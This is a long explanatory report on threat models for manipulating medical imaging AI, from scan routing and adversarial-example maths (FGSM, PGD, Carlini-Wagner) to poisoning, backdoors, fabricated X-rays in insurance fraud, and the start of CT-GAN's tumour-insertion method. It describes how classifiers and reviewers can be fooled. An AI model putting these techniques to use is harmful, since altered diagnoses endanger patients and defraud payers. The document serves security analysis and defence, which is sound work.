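# Threat models for adversarial manipulation of medical imaging AI in clinical use

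## How scans reach clinical AI, and what a threat model specifies

Hospitals use artificial intelligence to mark findings on medical scans, to move urgent scans up the reporting queue and, in a few places, to report normal scans without a radiologist. Adversarial manipulation means deliberately altering a scan, the data a model learned from, or the model itself so that the output is wrong in a way that suits the attacker. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 692 AI algorithms for clinical use by December 2023, 531 of them for radiology, according to *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024). *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveys research attacks on models for chest X-rays, retinal images, brain MRI and endoscopy.

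An attack that works in a laboratory may not work in a hospital, where the conditions that researchers assumed may not hold. A threat model specifies those conditions: who the attacker is, what they want, what access and knowledge they have, and which safeguards they face. Their access and the safeguards depend on the route a scan takes to the AI.

### The route of one chest radiograph

Suppose a general practitioner in England requests a chest radiograph for a patient. This plain X-ray image is often the first test for lung cancer. A radiographer takes the image, and the X-ray unit saves it as a file in DICOM, the standard format and network protocol for medical images. The file contains the pixels and a header, a set of text fields that record the patient's identity, the type of examination and the technical settings. Even at this stage, an attacker could change what lies in front of the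 detector or alter the image on the unit's console.

The unit sends the file to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores scans and distributes them around the hospital. Someone with access to the network could change pixels on the way, as researchers have done with CT scans. Someone with write access to the archive could change them later, and would usually have time to do so before the scan is reported. In the LungIMPACT trial, run at five English hospital trusts, the median wait for a chest X-ray report was between one and two days (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*).

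A copy of the scan goes from the PACS to the AI. The LungIMPACT hospitals replaced the patient's identity with a code and sent the image to qXR, a cloud product of the Indian company Qure.ai. Other hospitals send only selected scans. *Artificial intelligence for MRI diagnosis of joints*, a review from 2021, describes a PACS that forwards scans by hand or according to the text in the DICOM header. Chatterjee and colleagues, who built a service that measures liver fat on CT for a group of US hospitals, select scans by billing code and header fields. Over 60 days, their clinical database listed 3,178 scans as potentially eligible. Of these, 2,697 reached the AI server, which rejected 1,706 for technical reasons such as slice thickness. Chatterjee and colleagues do not discuss tampering, but their system suggests that changing a header field could keep a scan from the AI without altering the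 image, and the loss would look like ordinary filtering.

An attacker with access to the server could alter the AI's copy of the image, the threshold above which the software raises a flag, or the model itself. A model may also arrive with a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the image contains a chosen trigger.

After analysing a scan, qXR returned marked-up images and a list of abnormality classes to the PACS and, on certain days, sent a notification to the worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their next scan. The liver service returned coloured overlays to the PACS and sent its measurements separately to the reporting software, where a dictation command inserts them into the radiologist's report. Anyone who can write to these return channels can delete the flag or edit the number without having to manipulate the image. A missing result would not stand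 out, because network errors already cause many losses. The liver service analysed 991 scans, but results for only 784 arrived, with network errors accounting for the rest.

Automatic insertion of AI findings into the report is still unusual. *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* (2024) describes how most detection tools show their findings in a separate window and the radiologist copies them into the report by hand. This is tedious, but it means a person handles the AI's output before it enters the report.

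For an attacker, the most important point on this route is where the PACS sends the AI its copy of the scan. If the scan is altered before then, both the software and the radiologist receive the altered version, so the radiologist must not be able to notice the change. A later change reaches only the software, while the radiologist still has the original, so it can be crude unless the marked-up copy comes back for a human to look at, as it did in LungIMPACT. The invisible alterations common in the research literature are therefore most useful to an attacker who can reach the scan before it is copied but has no other access.

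### Three uses of the output, and the human check in each

Software used as a second reader puts its marks beside the image while a person reads it. In LungIMPACT, a radiologist or reporting radiographer reported every film with qXR's marks available, so each film got the full human reading it would get in a hospital without AI. That reading would not necessarily expose tampering. The AI and the human report disagreed on 28,261 of 93,326 films (30.3%), and expert reviewers found something that called for action in 6,750 of those, so one planted disagreement would not stand out. Removing a correct mark might also change less than an attacker hopes, since readers do not always heed the marks. Of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, 53 had an abnormal AI result and a normal human report.

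In triage, the software changes the order in which people read scans. Woznitza and colleagues randomly switched qXR's worklist notifications on or off each day. With notifications on, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34.1. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days against 46, a difference well within chance. A person still read every film. If correct flags help patients on this pathway so little, suppressing them would probably do only limited harm there, though delays are more dangerous in an emergency department when a patient with a collapsed lung is in the queue.

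A false output can change how a radiologist reads a film as well as delay the reading. Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, interviewed 16 staff at Glasgow hospitals that used qXR for triage. Films without a flag still went to a radiologist, but some staff feared that colleagues would be falsely reassured and read them less carefully. One radiologist described the opposite effect, having sought second opinions on young patients' films only because the software had marked the roots of the lungs as abnormal.

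Some autonomous systems report scans in place of a radiologist, including ChestLink, which the Lithuanian company Oxipit developed for adult chest X-rays. The software signs off normal studies without a radiologist's reading and sends all others to the worklist, according to *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, a product page from Sectra, the Swedish firm that now owns Oxipit. Sectra's *Oxipit* dates the launch to 2022, with a class IIb CE mark (European certification for a medium-to-high-risk device). A clinic in Kaunas that performs about 110,000 chest examinations a year uses the software for preventive check-ups, according to the company's account in AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Check-ups are a natural market for software that signs off only normal studies. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, an evidence review of January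 2026, puts the share of chest radiographs that show disease at 1% to 20%, so most reading time goes on healthy people.

The practice is spreading to other kinds of scan. In September 2026 the German company Vara obtained a CE mark for software that can clear plainly normal mammograms without a radiologist (AuntMinnieEurope, *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*). British law forbids the practice for now, because the UK's radiation regulations require a human to sign every report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*).

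When the software clears a film, no human checks it at the time of the report. Nash and colleagues point out that a later check is lost too, because hospitals look for errors by comparing readings, and a cleared film has no second reading. They suggest that radiologists re-report a random sample of cleared films. Vara's system instead monitors daily performance at each site. Both measures suit faults that affect many patients, but they are weak against a single altered film. If radiologists re-read one cleared film in twenty, the altered one has a 95% chance of not being re-read.

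Even a manipulated film that somebody did catch might not raise suspicion. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran another product, Annalise CXR, on 63,083 films from five British hospital sites without letting its output influence care. It classed 12,422 as normal, and the reviewers found 31 clinically significant misses. These errors occurred on unaltered images, so a hospital that discovered a miss caused by manipulation would have good reason to assume it was another ordinary error.

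### Adversarial examples

Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, define an adversarial example as an image with deliberate perturbations that trick a model into misclassifying it. The usual formal definition adds two conditions. Write an image as a list of pixel values x, the model as F, and the correct reading as y, with F(x) = y to begin with. An adversarial example is an image x′ for which

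- the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, a small number;
- F(x′) ≠ y, so the model is now wrong;
- y is still the correct reading of x′.

In a targeted attack the second condition is stricter, and F(x′) must equal a particular wrong answer that the attacker has chosen.

The last condition separates an adversarial example from a forgery. If someone paints a tumour into a scan and the model reports a tumour, the model has correctly classified a forged image. Researchers who make thousands of altered images cannot ask a radiologist to confirm that each still shows the same thing, so they use the distance bound as a substitute. The most common bound limits the largest change to any one pixel: |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i. Another limits the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

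In radiology, pixel distance is an imperfect measure of whether a change to an image affects the diagnosis. A small lung nodule covers few pixels, so an attacker could erase it within a modest Euclidean budget and change the correct reading. Shifting the whole image slightly to the left doesn't affect the diagnosis, even though it produces a large pixel distance.

A linear classifier shows why small changes can suffice. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and calls the image abnormal if the total is above zero. Suppose an image has four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1:

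- pixels x = (0.60, 0.40, 0.70, 0.30)
- weights w = (2, −1, 1, −2), constant −0.80
- score = 1.20 − 0.40 + 0.70 − 0.60 − 0.80 = 0.10, so "abnormal"

The attacker can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.02, about five steps on a 256-level grey scale. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight and brightens each pixel with a negative weight, giving x′ = (0.58, 0.42, 0.68, 0.32). The score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.02 × 6 = 0.12, to −0.02, so the classifier now labels the image normal.

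When an image has more pixels, each one can change less and still move the score by the same amount. A common input size, 224 by 224, has 50,176 pixels. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.001 and each pixel changes by one grey level (1/255), the score moves by about 0.20 when all the changes push it in the same direction. That is twice what the example needed. Random changes mostly cancel, and typically move the score by about 0.0009. This is why a model can tolerate ordinary image noise but fail on a pattern of the same strength that someone computed to mislead it.

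A more cautious cut-off also makes a false "normal" somewhat harder to force. Suppose a hospital lets the four-pixel classifier clear an image as normal only when the score is below −0.10. The attacker then needs a change of just over 0.033 per pixel, up from just under 0.017. Developers of autonomous systems do choose cautious cut-offs, to avoid accidental misses. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which sensitivity was above 99% but the software recognised only 28% to 67% of the normal films. A film with obvious disease scores far above the cut-off, so it is harder still to push across.

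A deep neural network is not linear, but close to any given image it behaves roughly as if it were. The gradient, which measures how much the model's error grows when each pixel rises slightly, takes over the role of the weights. Three standard attacks use it:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the error: x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient). On a linear classifier this is exactly the four-pixel calculation. It is fast, and on a strongly curved model it often misses.
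- Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues made standard in 2018, takes many small steps of the same kind and recomputes the gradient after each. Whenever a pixel strays more than ε from its original value, the method pulls it back to the limit. It usually succeeds where a single step fails.
- The attack of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, from 2017, fixes no ε in advance. It searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong answer, by minimising the size of the change plus a penalty that stays positive until the model errs. It is slower and tends to yield fainter alterations.

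All three need the gradient, which requires knowledge of the model's internals. Attacks that use this knowledge are called white-box attacks. Black-box attackers lack it, and Chang and colleagues divide their attacks by what the model returns. An attacker who receives confidence scores can see how they change from one query to the next, while one who receives only the final label learns less from each attempt. An attacker may also prepare the image on a surrogate, a model of their own, and hope that the image transfers, meaning that it also works on the hospital's model. Chang and colleagues use "gray-box" for cases in between, such as knowing a model's architecture without its weights or owning data similar to its training set.

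### Attacks on inputs, on training and on confidentiality

The preceding paragraphs all concern attacks in which the attacker alters the input to a finished, uncompromised model. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, call this evasion and distinguish it from data poisoning and model extraction. Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025), in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, also classify attacks by their timing, as well as by the attacker's knowledge and goals. The timing has practical consequences. Altering an input usually takes minutes or hours and affects one patient.

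Poisoning happens before the model reaches the hospital, perhaps long before. The attackerslips altered images or false labels into the training data, or tampers with the model's weights, and the damage then extends to every scan that meets a condition the attacker chose. The attacker needs access only to the data or the supplier, not to the hospital. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the whole model worse. Chang and colleagues class this as an attack on availability, along with inputs that exhaust the server's computing time.

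Attacks on confidentiality expose information about the training data or the model without causing a wrong reading. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's scan was in the training set. Chang and colleagues cite a demonstration on models that estimate age from brain MRI. In model extraction, the attacker sends the model many queries and trains a copy on its answers. The copy has commercial value, and the attacker can also compute gradients on it to prepare altered inputs for the original model.

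### Who would attack

Chang and colleagues list five types of attacker. The table gives the motives, access and knowledge that they attribute to each.

| Attacker | Motive | Access | Knowledge of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | A false "healthy" result to avoid stigma, or a false "ill" one to move up a surgical waiting list | None to hospital systems; controls data that the patient supplies, as in telemedicine | Black-box |
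| Medical practitioner | Payment for needless treatment, insurance fraud | Can submit scans and see results, sometimes with the software's explanations | Black-box |
| AI service provider | Extracting private data | Training data, model and outputs | White-box |
| Insurer or other third party | Profit that depends on the AI's predictions | Very little; would need a partner | Limited |
| Criminal or business competitor | Ransom or the sale of patient data; discrediting a rival | Nearly everything short of direct control of the model | Gray-box or black-box |

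Few of the attackers in this list have both a strong motive and the means to act on it. The provider has the most access, but security researchers usually assume that it keeps the model sound and might at most look at the data. Insurers may have the strongest financial motive but have almost no access. Chang and colleagues allow for this by noting that attackers can work together. An insurer with an accomplice at the software supplier would combine its own motive with the accomplice's access.

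The list is based on reasoning about roles rather than on recorded cases, and it assumes that criminals and competitors have more access than they probably would. It also has no obvious category for insiders who maintain the hospital's systems. Chang and colleagues define practitioners as people who work at or near the point of care, which includes radiographers and nurses but not the administrator who maintains the PACS or the contractor who services the link to the AI server. These people may know nothing about the model and still be able to alter any scan or result in the hospital.

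The attack scenarios in the research literature differ widely in technique, but the same four questions apply to all of them:

1. What access does the attack need? Submitting one's own image, standing on the hospital network, writing to the archive and supplying training data are very different achievements, and a demonstration on files in a researcher's folder assumes one of them without showing it.
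2. What knowledge does it need? An attack that requires the gradient of a commercial product is out of reach for most people with a motive, unless a surrogate serves nearly as well.
3. What does the attacker gain over a simpler crime? A clinician who wants to bill for treatment that never took place can write a false note. A criminal inside the network can encrypt the archive and demand a ransom. Altering pixels makes sense only where it achieves something that the cruder method cannot, such as a false result that nobody recognises as an attack.
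4. Who would notice, and when? It may be the radiologist who reads the same image, a colleague who compares it with last year's film, an auditor who happens to draw it for review, or the patient, months later, when the disease declares itself.

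## Manipulated or fabricated images submitted for payment or as evidence

A clinic that bills an insurer can alter a scan without breaking into any system, because it made the image, holds the file, and is the party the insurer expects to send a copy. Claimants and litigants who submit their own scans are in a similar position. An altered image still has to get past any later review, which may be a reading by software or a person, or a comparison with the patient's other records.

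### The argument from billing

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, argued that financial incentives would lead people to use adversarial examples in medicine. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate they cite puts medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Insurers pay according to codes that record diagnoses and treatments. Some providers enter codes for more expensive services than they delivered, a practice known as upcoding. Insurers respond by demanding test results as proof and screening claims with software. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to also require an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before paying, which would let anyone who could secretly control the algorithm's output control the payment.

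A year later, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) made the argument in Science, in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*. Providers already adapt their claims to the software that screens them, and not always dishonestly, because choosing among accurate codes can change the insurer's decision. The paper cites the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, whose website advised against billing for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity because insurers tend to reject that combination. The society recommended billing instead for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as hypertension.

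This is good evidence of motive but weaker evidence that anyone will alter pixels, since it also shows how much a provider can achieve by choosing codes. According to the 2019 article, nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in healthcare.

Drug companies and insurers, as well as clinics, may have a financial motive to alter images. If regulators let software measure tumours in drug trials, a company could alter the scans taken after treatment. In one study, the median cancer drug earned $1.67 billion within four years of approval. Finlayson and colleagues also imagine an insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever software confirms diabetic retinopathy, and that alters mildly positive images to avoid the cost. This example is less convincing because an insurer that runs the software could raise the threshold for a positive result instead. It would need to alter the images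 only if an independent body ran the software.

### Three classifiers before and after the attack

To test whether such attacks would work, Finlayson and colleagues trained three classifiers on public images. The first used fundoscopy images (photographs of the back of the eye) to detect diabetic retinopathy serious enough to need a specialist. The second used chest radiographs to detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung), and the third used dermoscopy images (magnified photographs of the skin) to detect melanoma. All three were based on ResNet-50, a widely available network already trained to classify everyday photographs.

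The researchers used projected gradient descent to make invisible changes, altering no pixel by more than 0.02. They also computed adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that an attacker can place on any image without preparing each one individually. They prepared the black-box versions of the attacks on an independently trained surrogate model. As a control, they pasted in patches from real images that the model had classified most confidently.

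| Input | Fundoscopy: accuracy (AUROC) | Chest radiograph: accuracy (AUROC) | Dermoscopy: accuracy (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0.0% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) |
| Invisible change, black-box | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |
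| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.4% (0.000) |

An AUROC of zero, which is far worse than guessing, means that the model scored every diseased case below every healthy one. This happened because the attack had pushed each image towards the wrong answer. With the control patch on chest radiographs, accuracy was 92.1% but AUROC was close to chance. Probably few films in the test set showed a collapsed lung, so a model could call nearly all of them normal and still be right most of the time.

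The black-box results are more relevant to a clinic, which would not have the insurer's model. The test favored the attacker, though, because the surrogate had the same architecture as the target. Finlayson and colleagues defend this choice by noting that most published medical classifiers are built on a few standard networks. They judged the changes invisible by looking at the images themselves and did not test this on clinicians. The patches, however, are plainly visible, so they are useful only where no person looks at the image.

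### Why not send another patient's scan?

A dermatologist who wants payment for removing a harmless mole could submit a photograph of somebody else's melanoma. This requires no surrogate model or computation. A better classifier would not stop it, because the photograph does show a melanoma.

People have fraudulently used chest X-rays to claim compensation from the Indian state of Rajasthan for silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing in stone dust. According to Medical Dialogues, an Indian medical news site, a hospital team investigated more than 7,000 cases and found 2,589 of them fake. Healthy people had used real patients' X-rays, with help from doctors, and one X-ray was reportedly used for hundreds of certificates. The state had paid 300,000 rupees each to 436 ineligible people, about 131 million rupees in total.

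Finlayson and colleagues argue that retinal photographs, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch a borrowed image by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones or searching past claims for the same body. Searching past claims should have exposed the reused X-rays in Rajasthan. An adversarial change would pass both checks because it leaves the identifying features alone. In the 2019 article, they describe how fraudsters might first borrow images from other patients, then move on to invisible changes once insurers start checking identity.

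Image generators weaken this reply. A fully generated scan matches nothing in a database of past claims. *Jekyll* (2021) demonstrated that an attacker can also use a generator to add disease to the patient's own scan, and the result may still pass for the same patient. Attackers therefore have more alternatives to invisible changes than they had in 2018. The table compares the options based on how each check works, not on an experiment.

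| Check | Another patient's image | Invented image | Patient's own image with disease added | Patient's own image, invisibly altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software reads it | Passes | Passes if realistic | Passes if realistic | Passes if the attack works on this model |
| Insurer searches past claims for it | Fails if already used | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Insurer matches it to the patient's earlier scans | Fails | Fails | May pass | Passes |
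| A doctor reads it | Passes | Passes if realistic | Passes if realistic | Passes only if the case is borderline |
| An auditor compares it by eye with the original | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| A computer compares it exactly with the original | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The invisible change has a clear advantage only when an auditor compares the submitted image with the original by eye, because the auditor sees the same mole in both and has no reason to suspect the file. If the mole is plainly harmless, however, the auditor will wonder why the software called it malignant. Finlayson and colleagues therefore expect fraudsters to choose borderline cases, which specialists disagree about anyway. Laboratories find that many moles removed in good faith are benign, so a dermatologist whose software-approved removals turn out benign can say that the moles looked doubtful, an excuse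 unavailable to someone caught with another patient's photograph.

Detection would then depend on the pattern across claims. Finlayson and colleagues cite a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Invisible changes to images would not have hidden that many procedures, but they would help a fraudster who bills for a few extra borderline removals each month. The profit would be smaller, and the fraudster would still have to build an attack that works on a model they have never seen.

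Many frauds don't require manipulated or fabricated images. In May 2026, police in Rajasthan accused doctors and laboratory operators of defrauding the state's health scheme, according to Rediff's *Doctors, Lab Operators Involved In Rajasthan Health Scheme Fraud* (2026). The doctors allegedly prescribed unnecessary MRI scans and changed the dates on reports. The scans themselves could be genuine, because the alleged lie was that patients needed them.

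### Where software already reads images for payment

Dental insurance has come closest to the arrangement that Finlayson and colleagues predicted. In 2021 human consultants still made the final decision on a claim and could take the software's analysis into account, according to *AI-Driven Transformation of Dental Benefits* (2021). Overjet now offers insurers software that analyses radiographs, photographs of the mouth and written notes. The software automatically approves claims that meet the medical criteria and sends the rest to human reviewers. Overjet's *AI: The New Standard for Utilization Review* advertises instant approval recommendations for more than 350 procedure codes and coverage decisions for over 100 million members. These are the vendor's figures, and they do not show how many claims no person reviews.

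The human check in this arrangement protects patients more than it protects the insurer. NovoDynamics' *Delta Dental of Michigan Clinicians Confirm NovoHealth Dental AI Achieves Exceptional Accuracy*, a press release from another vendor, says that a qualified clinician must review a claim before a dental insurer may deny it on clinical grounds. Insurers lack the staff to review every claim and usually rely on spot checks for the rest. A successful manipulation would therefore place a dishonest dentist's claim among those that get the least human review. A failed one would go to a reviewer, but it would look like an ordinary claim that fell short of the criteria, so neither outcome would necessarily alert anyone to the manipulation.

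Some dentists can also learn the outcome early. Overjet says its ReviewPASS service, launched in March 2025, will tell dentists while the patient is still in the chair that a claim will bypass clinical review at major insurers (Overjet, *Give Patients Cost Clarity in Real Time*, 2025). The service covers more than 300 procedures, including crowns and implants. If its answer depends on the submitted radiograph and a dentist can ask again with a different version, the service would give an attacker the yes-or-no feedback that some black-box attacks need. Limiting repeated requests would remove most of that opportunity without inconveniencing honest dentists much. Even without such a limit, reusing a radiograph of a badly decayed tooth would be far easier than a black-box attack, unless the insurer searches for duplicates.

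Rajasthan has added software to its silicosis scheme. A presentation on the website of India's National Conference on e-Governance (NCEG) describes an AI "first-line reader" that classifies each uploaded chest X-ray as positive or negative and puts suspected cases first. Radiologists and certifying officers keep the final decision, according to Drishti IAS, an Indian exam-preparation publisher. An invisible change to a healthy person's X-ray should therefore fail, because an honest radiologist would see healthy lungs. A corrupt radiologist could still cite the software's positive result if an investigator questioned the certificate.

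Scammers already use AI to fake accident scenes and exaggerate damage in motor insurance claims, according to eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026). The £233 million covers all the suspect claims that the British insurer Aviva detected in 2025, not only those with AI-made evidence. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing, attributes the wider risk to the habit of accepting a picture in place of the object. A health insurer can often ask the hospital whether a scan took place, while a car insurer may have nothing to compare the picture with.

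There appears to be no published case of a health insurer paying a claim based on a generated or invisibly altered scan. RecentlyHeard's *AI-powered Healthcare Fraud Has Insurers On Their Toes* reported in 2026 that neither UPMC, a large hospital and insurance group in Pittsburgh, nor the agency that runs Pennsylvania's Medicaid programme had seen a significant number of AI-generated fraud attempts of any kind. This is weak reassurance, because successful forgeries would not be counted. Highmark, another Pennsylvania insurer, is adding a tool that checks the pixels of medical images for anomalies. Its head of investigations also values tips from patients who receive letters about care that never happened. Such tips can expose invented treatment but not an unnecessary operation that really took place, because the patient would find nothing wrong with the letter.

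### Whether radiologists recognise a fabricated X-ray

In March 2026, the journal Radiology published a study by Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues, in which 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 radiographs, half of them fabricated. RSNA, the journal's publisher, describes the study in its press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), and Neuroscience News reprints the abstract in *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

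The images came in two sets. One contained 77 real radiographs of various body parts and 77 that the researchers had made with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The other contained 55 real chest radiographs and 55 from RoentGen, an image generator from Stanford. RoentGen is a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Its developers adapted a general image generator to chest radiographs and the wording of radiology reports, so a user can request a finding in a short phrase.

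At first the radiologists did not know the purpose of the study. They rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT set and gave diagnoses, and then the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 volunteered that some images were AI-generated. The 41% in many headlines is therefore the share of readers who suspected AI after seeing 77 fabricated images, not the share of those images they recognised. NDTV's *Deepfake X-Rays Indistinguishable From Real Images, Fooling Even Doctors Now, Finds Study* wrongly said in its summary that radiologists detected "only 41% of fakes". The figure is also imprecise because there were only 17 readers, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 64%.

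The researchers then told the radiologists that some images were fabricated and asked them to tell those from the real ones. Mean accuracy was 75%, and individuals ranged from 58% to 92%. On the RoentGen set, the mean was 70% and the range was 62% to 78%, with no clear difference between the two sets (P = 0.07). Years of experience made no measurable difference to accuracy, although specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists.

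Accuracy reflects errors on real images as well as fake ones, so the 75% figure alone cannot support NDTV's conclusion that about one fake in four went undetected. In a test with equal numbers of real and fake images, a reader who caught every fake but labelled half the real images fake would also score 75%.

Wrongly flagging genuine films would be a serious problem for an insurer. Suppose one film in 1,000 is fabricated and a reader correctly identifies 75% of both fabricated and genuine films. Among 100,000 films, the reader would flag 75 of the 100 fakes, along with 24,975 genuine films. Only about 0.3% of the flagged films would be fake. Screening every claim by eye would therefore not work at this level of skill, though taking a second look at claims that were already suspicious could still help.

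The study also tested four vision-language models on the same task. On the ChatGPT images, GPT-4o reached 85% accuracy and GPT-5 83%, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached 59% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. None caught every fake. GPT-4o had generated the ChatGPT images itself, and its accuracy fell to 75.5% on RoentGen's images, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The four models' scores on the RoentGen set ranged from 52% to 89%, so performance on one generator's images is a poor guide to performance on another's. This matters to anyone buying a detector, because the fraudster chooses the generator. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at both making and spotting fakes.

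The same radiologists gave the right diagnosis for about 92% of images, whether real or fabricated, according to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine. A radiologist diagnoses a fracture by looking for a break in the bone, and a good fake contains one. To recognise the fake, the radiologist has to notice features that don't affect the diagnosis, such as grain that is too even, bones that are too smooth or lungs that are too symmetrical. Radiologists spend years learning to ignore differences in image quality, so it is not surprising that experience did not help them detect fakes.

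Diagnostic software that recognises real fractures well would probably also accept convincing fake ones, although Tordjman and colleagues did not test commercial products. Training a fracture detector to resist adversarial examples would not help it catch a fabricated film, which is a forgery and not an adversarial example.

Tordjman considers fraudulent litigation a serious risk, although the press release mentions no actual case. A personal-injury claimant would normally have to convince human experts, including the other side's, so an invisible change aimed at software would achieve little, and a fabricated fracture would be a more plausible attempt. Unlike the study's readers, these experts could ask for the original DICOM file, earlier films and the hospital's record of the examination. A claim settled by correspondence on the basis of one emailed picture has none of these protections.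 The reinsurer Gen Re advises liability claims handlers to look for identical documents in several claims and for warnings from AI-detection tools. Searching for duplicates would not catch a claimant who generates a new picture for every claim.

### Signatures and watermarks at acquisition

If neither people nor software can reliably recognize a fake by its appearance, an image's origin has to be proved another way. Finlayson and colleagues proposed in both papers that the imaging device store a hash at the moment of capture. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one pixel changes the code. Anyone can later compute the hash of the submitted file and compare it with the stored one.

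RSNA's release recommends a cryptographic signature linked to the technologist who took the image. The device combines the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The release also suggests invisible watermarks, which place information about ownership or identity in the pixels.

A digital signature would be far more reliable than a radiologist's impression for detecting manipulation. It would reveal an invisible change as readily as an added tumour, and a fabricated image would have no valid signature unless the forger had a signing key. To stop people from submitting another patient's image, the signature must also cover the patient's identity, and the technologist must have recorded that identity honestly.

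Honesty is hard to assume here, because the clinic that owns the machine may also be the attacker. After the silicosis fraud, the Rajasthan health department recommended action against six doctors, six radiographers and two radiologists in a single district. Radiographers would be signing the images. A signature would at least show who had vouched for each image, which could deter some radiographers. Someone other than the clinic would have to keep the record so that the clinic couldn't quietly replace it. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest sending the raw images straight to an independent party for analysis.

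Signing an image does not protect against manipulation before capture. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an ophthalmologist who fixes an adversarial patch to the camera lens, so that the image is already manipulated when it is hashed. They tested their patches only by inserting them into digital files, and a pattern on a lens would probably be out of focus. A simpler method is to change the camera angle. According to the 2019 article, rotating an image to a particular angle can be enough to fool a classifier. A dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle, and could also take 20 photographs and submit whichever one the software classifies as malignant. Every photograph would be genuine and carry a valid signature. These methods are harder to use in radiography, because radiographers follow standard positions and each extra exposure adds to the patient's radiation dose.

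Digitised film creates another gap. The NCEG presentation shows the patient's X-ray being digitised before upload. If a clinic scans a printed film and signs the scan, the signature proves only that somebody scanned that film on that day, not when the X-ray was taken or whose chest it shows.

Routine compression or cropping changes an image's hash, so an insurer that accepts only exact copies will reject many genuine images. Watermarks can survive some of this processing, but an expert interviewed by Radiology Today warned that deepfake techniques are already getting better at duplicating them. Companies could instead watermark the images their generators produce, but a fraudster using an open-source model such as RoentGen can skip that step.

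Most scans would lack a signature for years, because medical computing changes slowly. Finlayson and colleagues give the example that most US hospitals in 2013 still used diagnostic codes dating from 1978. An insurer that refused every unsigned image would reject honest claims for patients scanned on older machines. It could begin by reserving automatic approval for signed images and sending the rest to a human reviewer, who could ask the hospital for the original.

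## Alteration of CT scans inside a hospital network

A clinic or claimant who forges a scan already has the file, but an outsider who wants to change someone else's diagnosis must reach the scan after the machine makes it and before a radiologist reads it. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) studied this attack on lung CT scans. They wrote software that adds or removes signs of cancer, tested the altered scans on radiologists and a diagnostic model, and checked whether they could intercept scans in a working hospital.

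The CT-GAN paper describes several kinds of attacker. Someone might add a tumour to a political candidate's scan so that the candidate withdraws, or erase a real tumour from the scan of a person they want dead. A criminal might alter a few scans and demand money to reveal which ones. (Altering one scan and claiming to have altered others could work nearly as well, since the hospital would have to doubt its whole archive.) The paper also lists insurance fraud, but describes a small clinic as a much easier target for it than a hospital. In every case the attacker must be able to change the scan but needs no knowledge of the hospital's AI.

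### Replacing a small part of the scan

A CT scan of the lungs is a stack of cross-sections that can contain more than 157 million voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. The best image generators of 2019 could handle about two million pixels. Mirsky and colleagues therefore left nearly all of the scan alone and replaced one small block at a time:

1. The software chooses a location. To remove cancer, it looks for the largest nodule, a small round growth that may be malignant. To add cancer, it picks a plausible spot inside the lung.
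2. It cuts out a block around that spot and rescales it to a cube 32 voxels wide, because the spacing of voxels differs between scans.
3. It blanks out a smaller cube in the middle, 16 voxels wide.
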